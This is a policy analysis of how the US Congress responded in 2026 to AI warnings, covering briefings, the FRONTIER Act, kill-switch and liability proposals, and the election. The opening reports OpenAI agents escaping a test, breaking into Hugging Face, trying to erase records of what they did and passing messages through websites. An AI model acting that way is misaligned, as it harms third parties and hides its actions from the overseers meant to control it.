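The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face in July also tried to erase the records of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit (2026). In September, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that six research groups had found at least ten other websites that the agents used to pass messages.

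Congress's first response was fairly quiet. Within days of the news, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later began a subcommittee investigation and sent Altman 16 questions. In his letter, Hawley called the way OpenAI had run the test "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

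### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned, gave up his shares and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

Coxon's post was evidence of what some insiders believed, and he made it more credible by giving up money to say it. It contained no new experiment or incident. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a "kill switch" bill with the Democrat Ted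 Lieu, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

Some Democrats weren't persuaded. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same member wanted a special committee to study AI in depth, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time doing so.

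That is a sensible way to divide work among 435 members, most of whom can't become AI specialists. But a member who hands the subject to a committee still has to decide whether to trust its conclusions, and this member had just rejected Coxon's warning partly because it sounded extreme. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, so how alarming a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true.

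### One demand and one briefing

Congress returned from recess on 14 September, and Schumer, by then the Democratic minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how the administration was testing powerful models, restricting China's access to technology and preparing for AI-enabled cyber attacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Officials could have answered these questions without settling how likely extinction is. No account of such a briefing seems to have appeared.

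Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held his own closed briefing two days later. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that Sanders had invited senators from both parties to spend an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution with AI. Cotra had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so senators could ask her what the agents had done.

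Stan noticed that no AI company was due to speak. This avoided one problem of the 2023 forums, where technology executives had a lot of access. But all three guests were known for taking catastrophic risk seriously, and nobody on the list had Omaar's role of arguing the other side. Sanders had also told senators in his invitation that the subject was the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity".

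Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He called the July intrusion a "little Chernobyl". The comparison conveys how a small failure can warn of a larger one, but Chernobyl killed people and made a large area uninhabitable. The intrusion did neither, so a senator who heard only the comparison might overestimate the harm.

Sanders hasn't published how many senators came, or any measure of their views before and after. At Harvard, an hour with a worried speaker raised many newcomers' estimates of the risk, so the briefing may have had a similar effect on senators who knew little about AI. But the senators who came were probably easier to persuade than those who stayed away.

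### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events by studying how governments respond to disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials to manage the problem quietly.

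Such an event raises a subject on the political agenda and helps people who already wanted a change. Birkland distinguishes attention from learning. A legislature can pass a law after a disaster because someone had a draft ready, even if no legislator understands the cause any better. Legislators can also learn something useful that never becomes law.

The July intrusion fits most of the definition. It was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that more capable agents could do much more damage. It fits the last condition less well, because the public and Congress learned the details in stages between July and September. Few voters would have noticed any effect on their own lives.

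Under the theory, existing proposals should also benefit, and this is roughly what happened. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written the FRONTIER Act in June, before the intrusion. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and reports of AI incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November.

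Coxon's resignation fits the theory badly because it harmed nobody, yet it seems to have prompted more activity in Congress than the intrusion had. One explanation is that Coxon's readers in September could connect his warning about uncontrollable AI with the intrusion, whereas in June it would have been only a prediction. His claim was also much easier to repeat than an investigator's account of what 700 agents were trying to do.

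### What the incident taught

An incident reveals a hidden danger, but only one version of it. In the July incident, one company's agents attacked another company, and they could in principle have been switched off. Kill switches, incident reports and liability for damage all suit a case like that.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called AI agents products and argued that companies should be liable if reckless design lets one "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He declined to take a side on whether AI could cause extinction, saying he didn't know whether the warnings were accurate. He was impatient with executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products cause.

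His proposal doesn't depend on anyone's risk estimate, which is an advantage in a divided Congress. But a court can award damages only after harm has occurred and only if someone is left to pay. A company worth a trillion dollars couldn't compensate people for a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the AI race.

The table applies four leading proposals to the July incident and to two harms that it didn't illustrate.

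| Proposal | An intrusion like July's | Criminals using a downloaded model | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Works if the company notices in time | Doesn't reach private copies | There is no single system to switch off |
| Liability | A court can identify the company and the victim | The developer can blame the criminal | Too many firms share the cause |
| Incident reports | Officials find out what happened | Someone first has to trace the attack to a model | No single day counts as an incident |
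| Tests before release | Testers may find the ability early | Testers may find it while the developer can still withhold the model | Tests of one model don't measure its effect on society |

Even for an intrusion, a kill switch helps only if the developer's monitoring detects the problem. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack itself, so OpenAI might not have known when to use a kill switch even with a perfect one in place.

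Members also worked on slower harms, mostly as questions about jobs and consumer rights. Warner proposed a retraining fund for workers, partly financed by data centres. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes human oversight of AI decisions about employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge those decisions. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework also covers cyber attacks, biological threats and agents that escape from test environments. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for AI emergencies, like the Cold War link with Moscow.

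### Why Trump and Johnson resisted

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports three further reasons he gave for rejecting new rules: that the United States was racing China and the winner would dominate, that his administration already had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

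The second reason has some substance, because the administration had made Anthropic suspend two models earlier in the year. But using the power to suspend models depends on the president's judgement, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to use it against a company that seems to be beating China.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted models to be safe, but said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He thought lawmakers should avoid panic, treat AI like earlier technologies and meet with AI companies' executives, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

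Johnson's worry about haste was reasonable. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, and lawyers would spend years arguing over a badly drafted definition of a frontier model. The China argument is strongest against a pause on development and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would take some of a company's time but wouldn't stop it from building anything.

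David Sacks, a Trump adviser on technology, made a different objection. He wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models could slow down without permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law so they could form a cartel, and a government approval process to protect them from lawsuits. Hawley, who wanted more regulation, agreed about the exemption. A warning from a company's chief executive could therefore make some Republicans more suspicious of the rules the company supported.

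### Divisions inside both parties

Some Republicans went much further than their leaders. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight because AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and power grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted a compulsory kill switch. Outside Congress, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon joined Sanders on 15 September in warning that AI companies were putting people at risk.

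Other Republicans kept to the party's position. Rand Paul of Kentucky said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. Within the administration, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

Democrats mostly agreed that Congress should act but disagreed about how. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Others preferred safety reviews and compulsory reports. Several committee leaders resisted a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

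Some opponents of the Cruz–Klobuchar talks wanted stricter rules, while others wanted none. The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, as Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

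A senator who thinks AI is harmless and one who thinks it is extremely dangerous could therefore both vote against such a bill. Anyone using votes to measure concern would also have to read the senators' reasons.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Members who became more active are easier to find than members who changed their view. Before Coxon resigned, Sanders already supported a pause, and Lieu and Moran had their kill-switch bill. Trump and Johnson opposed urgent regulation throughout. Thune and Cruz were willing to negotiate, which was notable because most Republicans in Congress had emphasised competition with China. But neither explained whether he now thought the risk was larger or simply expected voters to demand action.

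The change in Trahan's bill is better documented. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and to add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Her new version would override state laws only where they were weaker. Obernolte hadn't agreed to these changes. The additions match what Coxon and the companies had warned about, but Trahan also needed a Republican partner less than she had in June, because her party had just won control of the House.

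No member of Congress seems to have publicly explained what they used to believe about the risk and which evidence changed their mind, as Amodei did in his September essay. Politicians have good reason not to, because opponents can quote the old position against them. Without such accounts or private surveys, nobody can tell how much the events of 2026 changed members' judgment of the risk.

### Separating the causes

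The intrusion, Coxon's resignation, the executives' statements, the briefings and an election campaign all happened within about four months. The order of events rules out a few explanations. Reports of the Cruz–Klobuchar talks appeared on 10 September, so neither Amodei's essay on 12 September nor Sanders's briefing on 16 September can have started the talks. The FRONTIER Act came before all of these events, so none of them can have prompted it.

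LaCasse reports that people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. This is the most direct evidence available about any of the causes, but the sources were anonymous and may have wanted to present the bill as a response to the week's biggest story. The title of Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), published the next day, implies that the senators had disagreed about these questions before. They were probably reviving earlier work, since two days is very little time to draft rules on liability and state law.

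On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI also emailed congressional offices asking them to pass safety legislation. Other groups had been lobbying for longer, including ControlAI, which had met staff in more than 90 offices. Any of these contacts might explain why a particular member was ready to act when the news broke.

The contents of the proposals also suggest where their ideas came from. Cantwell's reference to agents escaping from test environments and Hawley's bill on liability for agents both point to the July intrusion. Rules about AI systems that improve themselves are more closely related to the warnings from Coxon and Amodei, and limits on data centres' electricity costs address complaints from voters. However, a member can copy an idea from the news without having learned much about it.

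Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and senators held their forums later that year, but no major law followed. A similar warning in 2026, after a real incident and during an election campaign, drew a much larger response. Models had also become far more capable by then, so this rough comparison can't show how much the incident itself contributed.

### Statements, bills and votes

Calling for urgent action is easy for a member, and introducing a bill is only slightly harder. Passing one requires colleagues to agree on the wording, and they couldn't agree on the wording of the main bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee couldn't take up the bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI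 safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On 16 September, within a few hours of Sanders's briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to approve a bill without a recorded vote. The bill would require a kill switch, controlled by the companies rather than the government, in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. A single objection blocks such a request, and Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

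The two senators were facing the evidence dilemma. Paul's example was a fair test of the breadth of Kennedy's bill, and a narrower definition might have addressed it. Paul's committee could also have given senators the learning time they lacked at the April roundtable. But Congress had already held nine forums and many hearings, so Kennedy had reason to doubt that more study would lead to a decision.

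The table compares what members did with what happened next.

| Action in 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statements after Coxon's post | AI and extinction | Dozens of members called for urgent action |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Catastrophic risk | No agreement before the election |
| Kennedy's request, 16 September | Kill switch | One senator objected |
| Warner's request, by 1 October | AI safety | A Republican objected |
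| Ratepayer Protection Act, September | Data centres' energy costs | Passed the House 417–3, then stalled in the Senate 57–43 |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, 9 November | Energy permits and costs | Senate voted 73–25 to take it forward |

A single objection could block each of the two requests, so their failure isn't evidence that most of the Senate opposed them. The recorded votes were all about energy, and even there, agreement on the problem didn't produce a law. The House bill called only for state regulators to consider making companies pay for new power infrastructure, and all but four Senate Democrats opposed it as too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed.

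Members were probably willing to vote on this part of AI policy first because voters can see a data centre and read an electricity bill. Each party also wanted the other on record a few weeks before an election. Jon Husted, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, was in a close race in Ohio, where his past support for data centres had become a problem.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues see an apparent mandate to address AI policy. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its result doesn't distinguish voters worried about extinction from those worried about their electricity bills. Many may have been thinking of data centres,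 since voters supported restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on them.

Another scandal then moved chip exports up the agenda. In November, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Members of both parties wanted to add limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and Johnson supported the idea. In September he had resisted urgent AI rules because they might help China, whereas chip limits would hinder it. The proposals already existed, and the defence bill gave them a way through Congress that the safety bills lacked.

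AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final AI bill would include. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Members still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state laws. That week Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control.

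Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump prefers voluntary measures, and in September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors. In November, Cruz still hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

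House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and three chairs, including Moran. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to consult its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what caused the incident and inform the rest of Congress. It cannot compel a company to answer. A special committee in the House could have that power, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one in November. In the Senate, Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on 1 December without saying whether he would support a joint committee on AI.
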